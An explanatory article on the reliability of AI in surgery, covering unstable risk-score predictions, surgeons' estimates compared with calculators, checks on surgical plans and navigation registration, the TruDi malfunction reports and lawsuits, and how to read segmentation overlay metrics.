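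The data came from 40,830 people with heart attacks, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. When the model was built from everyone, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% got predictions between 15% and 25% from refitted models. When it was built from only 500 people, that range widened to about 0% to 80%. The c-statistic did not reflect this difference, since it was 0.80 for the large dataset and 0.82 for the small one. A model's errors for individuals can largely cancel out in a statistic that summarizes all patients.

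More data solves only part of this problem. Barreñada and colleagues built models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They varied choices that different research teams might reasonably make: the type of algorithm, how to measure the tumour, how to handle missing results, and which of three European hospitals supplied the patients. They trained a model for each of the 594 combinations on each of 100 random samples, then applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

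When all the models were built the same way, using 10,000 training patients, the predictions for a typical patient spanned 4 percentage points. Across all the ways of building the models, they spanned 39 points, and for one patient 99. With surgery recommended based on a 10% risk threshold, an average of 11% of the models led to a different recommendation from the majority, barely fewer than the 12% with 400 training patients. Yet the average c-statistic stayed at 0.92 to 0.93.

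These figures probably overstate how much models that predict death after an operation would disagree about a patient. In this data 37% of tumours were cancerous, and predictions can vary more for a common outcome than for a rare one. The large training sets were also synthetic. On the other hand, every model used the same six inputs, and changing those would have added disagreement. The finding that good models often disagree about the same patient probably applies to other scores, but the spread of 39 points shouldn't be assumed for them.

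Suppose the developers refit the hospital's model 200 times and the middle 95% of the aneurysm patient's predicted risks run from 6% to 22%. If the predictions follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, about 50 of the 200 models would predict a risk above the 15% threshold. The hospital could easily have ended up with one of those models, and the surgeon would then have advised him against the repair.

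The score is still useful here. The average of the 200 predictions is about 12.5%, so if she had to decide from the model alone, she should still operate. Riley and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty does reverse the decision. A man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the uncertainty is 4.7%. Such reversals happen mainly when the estimate is very close to the threshold. More often, the surgeon can use the spread to judge how much she could gain from further information. If the threshold were 30%, the whole range from 6% to 22% would fall below it, and she could decide without another test. A threshold of 15% falls inside the range, so another test could change the decision, and an elective patient has time for one.

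Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit to the population justifies using it, even if an equally good model would advise some patients differently. That seems right as a defence of having a policy, but it gives the surgeon no grounds for telling the man that his own risk is 12%, as though someone had measured it. She would also struggle to find out how wide the range is. One widely used calculator for head injuries shows an interval beside each risk, another doesn't, and the MySurgeryRisk team lists uncertainty estimates as a future addition.

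### Surgeons compared with scores

In the interview study *Surgeons’ views on preoperative medical evaluation*, surgeons described estimating risk themselves with "the eyeball test". None regularly used a formal calculator, and one said of disagreements with a consultant's assessment, "I still trust myself more."

That confidence has some basis. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. Surgeons' c-statistics for death after surgery ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. At least one scoring tool did better in every study that made the comparison, but the average gain was only 0.05, and some researchers had tested a new tool on the same patients they used to build it. Surgeons were worse at calibration, overestimating the risk of death in five of the six studies that allowed the calculation,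 typically by half or more. Only two studies tested AI tools, which the reviewers found unremarkable compared with conventional ones.

POTTER has had two direct comparisons with surgeons. For *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023), researchers wrote up 150 real emergency patients as cases and randomised 30 surgeons to predict the outcomes with or without the calculator. The c-statistics were:

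| Outcome within 30 days | Surgeons alone | POTTER alone | Surgeons with POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Bleeding that required transfusion | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.834 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.712 |

For death, bleeding and pneumonia, surgeons who saw the POTTER calculator's predictions closed much or most of the gap between unaided surgeons and the calculator. For ventilator dependence, they did no better than unaided surgeons, even though POTTER's lead was almost as large as for bleeding. For septic shock, unaided surgeons and POTTER did equally well, but surgeons who saw its predictions did worse than either. With 15 surgeons in each group, chance could explain some of this, but the results don't suggest that surgeons could tell when to trust the calculator.

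Written cases leave out everything a surgeon learns by examining the patient. Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, avoided this by asking 17 surgeons in Pittsburgh for their predictions just before 150 real emergency operations. For death, the c-statistic was 0.843 for the surgeons, 0.848 for POTTER and 0.815 for the American College of Surgeons calculator. The surgeons' figure was almost the same as in the written cases, so examining the patient doesn't seem to explain why the gap closed. POTTER's figure was lower, in a different hospital with many transferred and transplant patients. Comparisons of c-statistics across hospitals are rough, though, because some groups of patients are easier to rank than others.

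Huckaby and colleagues also conclude that both surgeons and calculators underestimated deaths, because 15% of the patients died while the median predictions were 8.5%, 4.8% and 7%. This inference is weak because, when most patients have a low risk and a few have a very high one, the median prediction is below the death rate even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

### Whether scores change estimates, decisions and outcomes

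In the most informative experiment on decisions, from 2016, researchers gave a national sample of US surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* reports that 384 surgeons saw only the cases and 395 also saw the output of a risk calculator. For a patient with mesenteric ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the bowel, the calculator put the risk of serious complications or death at 25%. Surgeons without the calculator estimated 64.6% on average, and those with it estimated 43.7%. For appendicitis, the calculator's figure was 5%, and surgeons' average estimates were 24.4% without it and 13.4% with it. The surgeons who saw the calculator's output also disagreed less with one another.

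Their recommendations did not change. Both groups averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale of how likely they were to recommend an operation. An average over four cases could hide shifts in opposite directions, but *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* describes a later experiment in cancer surgery with the same result. Risk data narrowed the surgeons' estimates but did not change their recommendations.

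One explanation is that the risk of operating is only part of the decision. In the companion study *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), surgeons were more likely to operate when they saw more benefit in operating and more risk in not operating. Perceptions of risk and benefit together accounted for 39% of the variation in their decisions. A surgeon who believes the patient will die without the operation has no reason to change her decision when she learns that operating is safer than she thought.

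Another explanation is that some surgeons consult the calculator after they have made up their minds. Emergency surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* described using it as leverage with patients and families, or to confirm an estimate they had already made. One said it could help "stack the deck against surgery". Surgeons who use a score this way aren't checking it or using it to check their own judgment.

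Surgeons can keep to their first estimate of a patient's risk even after seeing a model's prediction. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, had surgeons predict complications in 100 cases, look at the MySurgeryRisk model's predictions, and predict again. For blood clots in the veins, the surgeons' c-statistic was 0.60 both before and after they saw the model's predictions, so they gained nothing from the model's much higher 0.92. For kidney injury, the surgeons scored 0.78 and the model 0.66, though that difference could be chance. The surgeons hardly changed their predictions here either, but this did no harm.

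An earlier pilot of the same system found that surgeons' accuracy improved after they saw the model's output, so the evidence is mixed. The more pessimistic result comes from a stronger design, the Perioperative ORACLE randomised trial. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* reports that access to machine-learning predictions in that trial did not improve clinicians' own predictions, because they anchored on what they already thought.

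The most encouraging result for patient outcomes comes from a Danish hospital's scheme, described in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. A model trained on 18,403 people who had surgery for bowel cancer sorted new patients into four groups by their risk of dying within a year. Each group received a set package of preparation and aftercare, which was more intensive at higher risk. Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of the 194 patients treated this way, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The hospital compared patients before and after the change rather than randomising them, so other improvements may have contributed. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the extra care. But staff knew in advance what to do at each level of risk, unlike the surgeons in the experiments above. Ren and colleagues have proposed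 a randomised trial across Florida hospitals that would measure complications directly.

### When to override a score

In the clinic, the surgeon watches the aneurysm patient struggle out of his chair and take three attempts to cross the room. If the model has no measure of frailty, she has evidence that its score doesn't include. Suppose that, among patients with the same inputs, those as frail as he is have twice the odds of dying. His odds then rise from 0.14 to 0.27, a risk of about 21%, which is well above the threshold. This adjustment matters more than most of the instability in the model.

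The same adjustment would make the surgeon less accurate if the score already accounted for the problem. Age, kidney disease and poor nutrition are often among the inputs, and they also explain much of why a patient looks frail. A surgeon who raises the risk estimate because a patient "looks old" may be counting age twice, so she needs to know which inputs the score uses.

She also has to allow for her own tendency to overestimate or underestimate risk. In one study of 5,099 heart operations in the review by Yang and colleagues, surgeons' predictions of death within 30 days averaged 1.64 times the actual rate. If she would have guessed 20% before seeing the score, and she overestimates to the same degree, her guess corresponds to about 12%, which agrees with the model. But no single correction works for everyone. The calculator in that study also overestimated, by a factor of 1.30, and in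 *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery* three surgeons underestimated complications while the model overestimated them. A surgeon can learn her own tendency only by recording her predictions and comparing them with what happened. Doing so may also improve her predictions. In one study in the review, surgeons' c-statistic for complications rose from 0.78 to 0.90 after feedback on earlier cases.

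Combining the surgeon's estimate with the tool's usually works better than choosing between them. Across five studies, Yang and colleagues found that models that included the surgeon's estimate had c-statistics 0.07 higher on average than surgeons alone and 0.04 higher than the tool alone. These effects were small, and one team tested its combined model on the same patients it had used to tune it. Combining can help when the surgeon and the tool err in opposite directions. In a study of leg amputations, the surgeons' predictions of death averaged 1.81 times the true rate, the tool's 0.55 times, and the combined model's 0.85 times. However, the consultants alone ranked patients slightly better than the combined model did. The American College of Surgeons calculator lets surgeons adjust its estimate in a limited way, by marking a patient's risk as somewhat or significantly higher.

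If a scan this morning shows fluid around the lungs, or a blood result has worsened since someone entered the data, the surgeon should update the inputs and rerun the score before adjusting it by instinct. If the score has no input for a factor, such as a long delay before transfer from another hospital, she has to estimate its effect herself.

The patient's goals change the threshold for operating but not the 12% risk. He may fear a rupture enough to accept a 25% risk, or he may say he would rather die at home than spend weeks on a ventilator, an outcome the mortality score doesn't include. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* makes the related point that a prognosis does not identify the best treatment. A surgeon who declines to operate because of the patient's goals hasn't overridden the score, and if she describes her decision as an override,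 nobody will be able to tell later whether the score was wrong.

### An elective clinic and an emergency laparotomy at night

The aneurysm patient can wait, so the surgeon can order a test of his heart and lungs, ask a geriatrician to assess his frailty, and see him again in two weeks. She needs the time because surgery and scanning are both reasonable, and only a few percentage points separate them. Most elective decisions are easier. *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)* reports a pilot of one calculator in elective consultations. Patients' calculated risks had no relation to whether they chose surgery, but the typical risk of death was only about 0.1%.

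Now suppose a woman of the same age arrives at two in the morning with a perforated bowel and the same score of 12%, with the same range of 6% to 22%. If she would almost certainly die without a laparotomy, an operation to open the abdomen, surgery is the better choice at any risk in that range. The surgeon has far less time to check the score, and far less reason to, because no plausible correction would change the decision to operate. A corrected score could still affect whether she goes to intensive care afterwards.

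The hard case at night is a very frail patient with a score of 55%, whose alternative to surgery is comfort care. The score may be unreliable for such a patient. MySurgeryRisk overpredicted deaths in this range, and Ren and colleagues found that their models were less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals and for those with severely disturbed physiology, who are common among emergency admissions. Some blood results may also be missing and replaced with medians. The surgeon's own estimate may be weaker too, since she has probably never met the patient. In one study in Yang and colleagues' review, surgeons predicted complications less well for urgent operations (c-statistic 0.65) than for elective ones (0.71). In another, they overestimated deaths after elective surgery by 29% and underestimated them after emergency surgery by 21%, though a third study found overestimates in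 both.

The surgeon has some time to check the score. Even patients in the more urgent of the two "urgent" classes typically wait nearly three hours for an operating room, long enough for most blood results to come back. She can check the inputs for missing or outdated values, rerun the score when the results arrive, and call the family to ask how the patient was managing a month ago and what the patient would want.

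## Checking a surgical plan and its alignment with the patient

A surgeon can check a surgical plan more directly than a risk score, by comparing it with the patient's scan before surgery and anatomy during surgery. She needs both comparisons because a plan that fits the scan perfectly can still lead an instrument to the wrong place if the navigation system has the wrong position for the patient or the instrument.

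In a third invented example, a surgeon needs a sample of a tumour deep in a man's brain. Planning software has outlined the tumour and the nearby blood vessels on his scan and computed a straight path for the biopsy needle. The path passes 2 mm from an artery. During the operation she will see only a small hole in the skull and will follow the needle on a navigation screen.

### From the scan to a finished plan

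The software starts by segmenting the scan. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* describes a system called AIJOINT that segments a knee scan in just under 4 minutes on average, compared with 129 minutes by the traditional method. However, a person who spends two hours segmenting a scan also looks at it closely and would probably notice a blurred image or an odd piece of bone. With the automated method, somebody has to check the scan for such problems separately.

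Small structures are harder to identify than large ones. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence‐Based Liver‐Related Semantic Segmentation Techniques and Applications* describes a model that maps the veins of the liver. The model made no errors on the three main hepatic veins or the first branches of the portal vein, but its error rate reached 4.4% for some smaller branches. Its developers used scans of 110 healthy liver donors, so it could make more errors in a patient whose tumour has pushed the veins aside.

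The surgeon can spot that a vessel is missing by scrolling through the original scan with the outlines drawn on it. She is less likely to notice this on the three-dimensional model, which looks just as smooth and complete without the vessel.

Many plans combine two scans, such as one that shows bone well and one that shows vessels. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0325-2026* (2025), Surgical Theater recalled a version of its planning software because large rotations could leave the second image out of line with the first. A surgeon can check for this by seeing whether a structure visible in both scans appears in the same place. Software may also fail to warn her about a poor scan. *psur report*, a list of recalls, includes a spine system that did not display its message about slice spacing when the slices were more than 2 mm apart. A surgeon who relied on that message would have assumed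 the scan was adequate.

*Assessment of preoperative planning and intraoperative accuracy of the AIKNEE system* describes how the system turns the segmented scan into a plan for a knee replacement. The system marks the axes of the thigh and shin bones, measures the angles between them, estimates how much bone to remove, predicts the implant size and simulates the implant in place.

An early mistake in the plan affects every later step that depends on it. If the software puts the centre of the hip 10 mm too far to one side on a thigh bone 400 mm long, the axis tilts by 1.4 degrees, and so does every cut planned at right angles to it. The planning report will still show a well-aligned knee, because the software measures alignment from the tilted axis. To find the error, the surgeon has to look at where the axis ends on the scan.

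Other faults don't appear on the scan. *Couinaud segment-aware deep learning on point clouds for major liver resection planning* explains that a liver resection must account for the tumour's extent and the vessels, and leave enough working liver. Software can measure the volume that will remain, but a patient with a scarred liver needs more than a patient with a healthy one.

Someone else may make most of the choices in a surgical plan before the surgeon is involved. In *Intra- and inter-operator reliability of three-dimensional preoperative planning in total knee arthroplasty*, a case planner from Think Surgical segmented 30 knees, selected the implant sizes and positioned the implants, following objectives that three surgeons had agreed beforehand. A surgeon who receives a finished plan like this may not find a reason to change it unless she looks for one.

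### How often surgeons change the plan

Few studies report how often surgeons change AI-generated plans before operating. The clearest figure is 0%, from *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, a study of hip replacement. The operating surgeon reviewed every segmentation and plan and could have edited them, but changed none. These were difficult hips, damaged by abnormal development or an old infection. The 0% covers only changes made before the operation, and the surgeon could still depart from the plan during it, for instance because of poor bone.

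Whether a 0% change rate is reassuring depends on how many of the plans were wrong. Suppose a surgeon reviews 100 plans, and each has a 5% chance of containing an error worth correcting. If she catches every error, the chance that she changes none of the plans is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If she catches half of them, the chance is about 8%. But if each plan has only a 1% chance of an error, a surgeon who catches every error still has a 37% chance of changing none. We therefore can't tell from the change rate alone whether the software is excellent or the surgeon's scrutiny is weak.

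Zero is also surprising because surgeons want different things from a plan. For example, they disagree about how to align a knee, so the three surgeons in the Think Surgical study had to settle their objectives first. A surgeon will make fewer changes to plans from software set up for her preferences, even if it doesn't measure anatomy any better.

For knee replacement, much of the evidence compares the implant size a model predicted with the size the surgeon used. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* reports that an earlier model based on demographic data matched the surgeon's size exactly in about 40% of cases, and a recent one that reads X-rays did so in about 89%. In a review it cites, predictions were within one size for 88.3–99.7% of thigh components and 90.0–99.9% of shin components. So with the best models, surgeons use a different size in roughly one knee in nine, usually one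 size larger or smaller.

A match between the predicted and implanted sizes is stronger evidence of the model's accuracy if the surgeon chose the size without seeing the prediction, because a surgeon who saw it may simply have followed it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* cites a comparison in which a model's exact agreement with the implanted sizes was over 22% higher than that of experienced surgeons planning conventionally. This is some evidence that a surgeon who rarely changes the model's plan could be right to accept it.

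*Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics* associates AI-assisted planning of joint replacements with 40% fewer revisions during the operation, operations about 12 minutes shorter, and about 50 mL less blood loss. These differences could arise because the plans were better or because surgeons accepted them without reconsidering. Surgeons who did that would make fewer revisions and finish sooner, and patients tend to lose less blood in shorter operations. The review also mentions slightly better function afterwards, which weakly favours better plans as the explanation.

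Comparing the plan with the result doesn't settle the matter either. *Real-World Outcomes of Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty* compared the two in 457 patients. For the rotation of the shin component, each extra degree in the plan was associated with an extra degree in the result. For the side-to-side angle of the thigh component, it was associated with only 0.17 of a degree more, which could be due to chance. The surgeons may have changed this angle during the operation to balance the ligaments. Or they may have planned nearly the same angle for everyone, which would leave too little variation to show a relationship.

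Spinal surgeons place screws through the pedicles, narrow bridges of bone beside the spinal canal. Herkner, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions*, compared software's recommendations with the screws that surgeons chose for 103 patients. They point out that correlation does not establish agreement, because if surgeons always chose screws 5 mm longer than the software recommended, the correlation would be perfect even though they had changed every plan. They therefore also used Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the average difference between two sets of measurements and the range that contains most of the differences. Other studies of plan changes would be more useful if they did the same.

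There is less evidence for operations on soft organs. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Resection* finds limited evidence that AI-built anatomical models alter surgeons' plans, their decisions during surgery or their patients' outcomes. To tell good plans from unexamined ones in any of these fields, researchers would need to know which plans were wrong. They could ask a second surgeon to plan each case without seeing the software's plan, then count how many of the real errors in the software's plan the first surgeon had corrected.

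### Registration and tracking

When the surgeon has approved the path to the brain tumour, the navigation system has to align the scan with the patient's head, a step called registration. The team fixes a reference tracker in place, and the surgeon touches several points on the face and scalp with a tracked pointer. The software then looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring each point xᵢ on the scan as close as possible to the matching point yᵢ that she touched, by minimising

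Σ |R xᵢ + t − yᵢ|²

The system can display the remaining mismatch, but only at the points she touched. The tumour is several centimetres from them, and a small rotation error has a larger effect further away. A small mismatch on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the error at the tumour is small.

The spine system with the missing message could also make a gross error by showing information turned by 180 degrees. A surgeon would usually notice an upside-down image but might miss a left-right reversal, because the two sides of a spine look alike.

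During the operation, the system tracks a marker on each instrument and locates the tip using a stored measurement of the distance between them. If that measurement is wrong, the screen shows the tip in the wrong place every time. The surgeon can't see the fault on the screen because a misplaced tip looks the same as a correctly placed one. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1343-2026* (2026) concerns a spinal chisel with the wrong geometry where the marker attaches, and *FDA recall Z-1737-2026* (2026) concerns a needle sensor that a manufacturer had programmed incorrectly. Neither notice mentions AI.

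The reference tracker can also move. In *Navigated hepatic tumor resection using intraoperative ultrasound imaging*, the team glued a sensor to the liver in 20 patients. It came off in three of them as the surgeon handled the tissue, which ended navigation. The researchers left those three patients out of their accuracy figures. That is fair for measuring accuracy when the system works, but a surgeon also needs to know how often it stops working. She will notice a sensor that has fallen off but may not notice one that has slipped by a few millimetres.

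Even robot-assisted surgery does not reproduce a plan exactly. *Accuracy Assessment of Planned Versus Actual Trajectories in Robotic-Assisted Spine Surgery* (Dave, Panthackel and colleagues, 2026) used scans taken around the time of surgery to compare 1,170 screws in 250 patients with their planned positions. The entry points were 2.27 mm from the plan on average, and the angle in cross-section was off by 3.7 degrees, which would move the tip of a 40 mm screw by about 2.6 mm. These differences include registration and tracking errors, any slipping of the drill, and possibly deliberate changes by the surgeons.

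### An error budget for a 2 mm margin

Suppose the typical errors in the brain biopsy are 0.8 mm for segmentation, 1.5 mm for registration, 0.5 mm for tracking, and 2.0 mm for tissue shift, the movement of the brain as fluid drains after the surgeon opens the skull. These values are illustrative. If the errors are independent, they sometimes cancel, so the total is less than their sum of 4.8 mm:

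√(0.8² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 2.0²) = √7.14 ≈ 2.7 mm

The path passes 2 mm from the artery, so the typical error is larger than the margin. If we treat each figure as the standard deviation of an error towards or away from the artery, and assume a bell curve, we can calculate the chance that the error is large enough for the path to reach the artery.

| Errors in the biopsy | Combined error | Chance that the needle is over 2 mm closer to the artery than planned |
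|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 mm | 23% |
| Perfect segmentation | 2.5 mm | 22% |
| Registration error halved | 2.3 mm | 20% |
| No tissue shift | 1.8 mm | 13% |
| Segmentation and registration errors always in the same direction | 3.1 mm | 26% |

Better AI would hardly help here, because segmentation is the part of this budget that depends on the model, and perfecting it lowers the chance by only about one percentage point. The errors combine as a sum of squares, which the largest error dominates. Eliminating tissue shift helps more but still leaves a chance of about one in eight, even though the combined error is then smaller than the margin. The last row matters because some systems register the patient by matching a surface that the software took from the scan, so a segmentation error can also distort the registration.

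To reduce the chance to 1%, the team would need a combined error of about 0.9 mm, which is less than the registration error alone. It is easier for the surgeon to reject the path and choose one that passes at least 6.2 mm from the artery. She can decide this the day before, with no time pressure, if someone has told her the system's typical errors.

### Touching a known landmark

In the operating room, surgeons usually do a quick check by touching a structure they can identify with certainty, such as the corner of the eye socket, and seeing whether the screen shows the instrument there. This takes a few seconds. If the position is clearly wrong, the surgeon can stop and register again. In the liver study, which used a single landmark for registration, registering took 45 seconds on average and nearly four minutes in one case.

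The check works well for large errors close to the landmark, but it can miss a rotation. If the scan is turned by 2 degrees around the point the surgeon touches, the screen shows no error there, but a target 80 mm away is off by 2.8 mm. On a smooth surface such as the forehead, the pointer can also be several millimetres off sideways and still appear to rest on the skin. Touching several sharp landmarks on different sides of the target, including at least one away from the midline, would reveal more of these errors.

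The skull doesn't move when the brain shifts, so checking the pointer against a landmark on the skull can't detect this shift, which is the largest source of error. The check can't detect segmentation errors either, because the pointer can be exactly where the screen shows it while the artery is outlined in the wrong place.

A surgeon who has checked the navigation system with an ordinary pointer has to repeat the check with the instrument she is about to use, and again whenever someone may have bumped the tracker. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that the manufacturer, Acclarent, told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with its TruDi system until they had installed new software, because the screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place. A check with a pointer would probably have missed this error.

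### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and computes the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined unconfirmed reports about TruDi that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the three years or so before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025. Most injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.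 Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

That is a rise from about three reports a year to about 25, which is enough to justify an investigation but doesn't establish that AI caused any of the injuries. The counts don't include the number of operations. If hospitals used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, reports could have risen this much with no change in safety. The FDA cautions that these reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they can't be used alone to assign blame. The counts may also be incomplete, so the true number of injuries could be higher.

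The reported errors also fit poorly with what the AI does. The machine learning labels anatomy and suggests a path, whereas registration and tracking determine where the screen shows an instrument. Navigation systems relied on both before they had AI. Adding AI could still have accidentally disturbed the tracking, since both are part of the same software. The FDA gave the cause of the 2023 curette fault as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The possible harms it listed included leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull, so a tracking fault could cause injuries like those in the reports. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists a later recall of 1,198 TruDi adapters, which could make the system less accurate than its specification in some combinations with the patient tracker.

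Reports about other AI devices have the same weakness. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Software may also have caused some of the other problems, since the nurse or surgeon who files a report may be unable to tell why a display was wrong.

The two patients who had strokes, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued. Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022 and Fernihough had one in May 2023. In this operation, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's records, he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If so, he had no reason to check. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some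 of the new technology, and that her surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the system.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which has owned Acclarent since 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any alleged injury.

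The court rulings so far concern access to evidence. Before suing, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath, and a trial court agreed. The Texas Court of Appeals in Fort Worth then directed the trial court to deny her request (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). She had not shown why she needed the deposition, according to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*. On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's petition concerning redacted parts of documents in a TruDi lawsuit, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. That ruling did not address whether the technology had injured anyone.

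The documents may show what the company knew and how it tested the software. To work out what happened in either operation, investigators would also need to know which version was running, whether the AI features were on, and where the screen showed the instrument when the artery was injured. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals keep a record of the software version, the information it provided and how the team responded.

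## Reading an anatomical overlay during dissection

A live overlay avoids the alignment errors of a navigation system because the model marks the same video image that the surgeon is watching, and that image shifts with the tissue. But the video is the model's only input, so it can't detect an artery that blood, fat or bone hides from the surgeon.

### From a video frame to an outline

Each frame in the London pituitary system has about two million pixels. For every pixel, the model computes the probability that it belongs to each structure the model has learned, such as 0.91 for the sella and 0.03 for a carotid artery. The software then labels every pixel with a sella probability above a threshold, such as 0.5, as sella and traces the border of that region on the screen. The line looks equally sharp whether the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.01 across it or only from 0.55 to 0.45.

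Choosing a lower threshold for the carotids would make the model outline more of the real arteries, but also more harmless bone.

Predictions can jump from one frame to the next, which makes the outline flicker. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, a study of robot-assisted surgery to remove the oesophagus, de Jong, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced the flicker by averaging the model's last ten predictions, with weights falling in steps of 0.1 from 1 for the newest to 0.1 for the oldest. This steadies the outline but also delays it. If an artery suddenly comes into view and the model immediately gives it a probability of 1, the average passes 0.5 only on the fourth frame, 0.12 seconds after the first.

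Processing also adds a delay, which was 50 to 100 milliseconds in the London system. An instrument moving at 20 mm a second travels 1 to 2 mm in that time. The delay hardly matters if the surgeon holds still while she consults the overlay, but it could matter if she cuts along the overlaid line.

### Precision, recall, IoU and Dice

To test a model, developers compare its outlines with ones that surgeons have drawn on frames from other patients. A pixel is a true positive (TP) if both include it, a false positive (FP) if only the model does, and a false negative (FN) if only the surgeons do. Four measures are common:

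Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's outlined area that is the structure, and recall is the share of the structure that the model outlined. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the model's outline and the structure, divided by the total area they cover. Dice also measures this overlap but gives a higher score when the overlap is partial. An IoU of 76% corresponds to a Dice score of about 86%, so a reader has to check which measure each paper uses before comparing models.

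Before the first operation, Khan and colleagues tested their model on video from 13 patients excluded from its training. The last three rows of the table convert their percentages into pixels.

| | Sella | Carotid arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| Recall | 88.0% | 13.6% |
| IoU | 76.0% | 12.2% |
| Dice | 86.4% | 21.8% |
| Outlined, of 1,000 true pixels | 880 | 136 |
| Missed, of 1,000 true pixels | 120 | 864 |
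| Further pixels outlined wrongly | About 159 | About 114 |

The result for the sella is about as good as anyone could expect. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared the outlines that different surgeons drew on the same 20 images. The Dice score between two consultants was 85.2%, and between two trainees it was 76.4%. The edge of the sella is a gradual change in the contour of the bone, so experts place it differently, and no model can match all of them.

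The result for the carotids is very poor, and recall is the weakest figure. Recall matters most for structures the surgeon must avoid, because a missed pixel is more dangerous than an extra one. Precision matters more for areas where she may cut, since extra pixels are the greater danger there.

An outline that is too small can get the same Dice score as one that is too large, even though only the large one could lead the surgeon onto an artery. If a sella covers 1,000 pixels, a model that outlines 800 of them and nothing else scores 88.9%. A model that outlines all 1,000 and another 250 beyond the edge also scores 88.9%.

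Accuracy, the share of all pixels that the model classifies correctly, is even less informative, because most of the image is background. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) lists a model for gallbladder surgery that was 95% accurate at marking the "no-go" zone but had a recall of 80%, so it left a fifth of the dangerous area unmarked. Another model's "go" zone had a precision of 48%, so about half of the area it marked as safe lay outside the area experts considered safe.

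Figures from the training data are also of little use. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines instruments and organs during keyhole surgery on the stomach. Its average recall was 0.89 on its training frames and 0.75 on new operations at the same hospital. On three recordings from other hospitals it was 0.77, which is reassuring, though each hospital contributed only one operation.

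### What a missing outline means

Given the test figures above, a surgeon who sees no carotid outline near her drill learns almost nothing about whether a carotid is there, though she may conclude that none is. Suppose the carotids fill 5% of the image, or 1,000 of every 20,000 pixels. The model outlines about 250 of those 20,000 pixels, of which 136 are carotid, and leaves 19,750 blank, of which 864 are carotid. A pixel inside an outline therefore has a 54% chance of being carotid, while one outside has a 4.4% chance, compared with 5% before she looked at the overlay.

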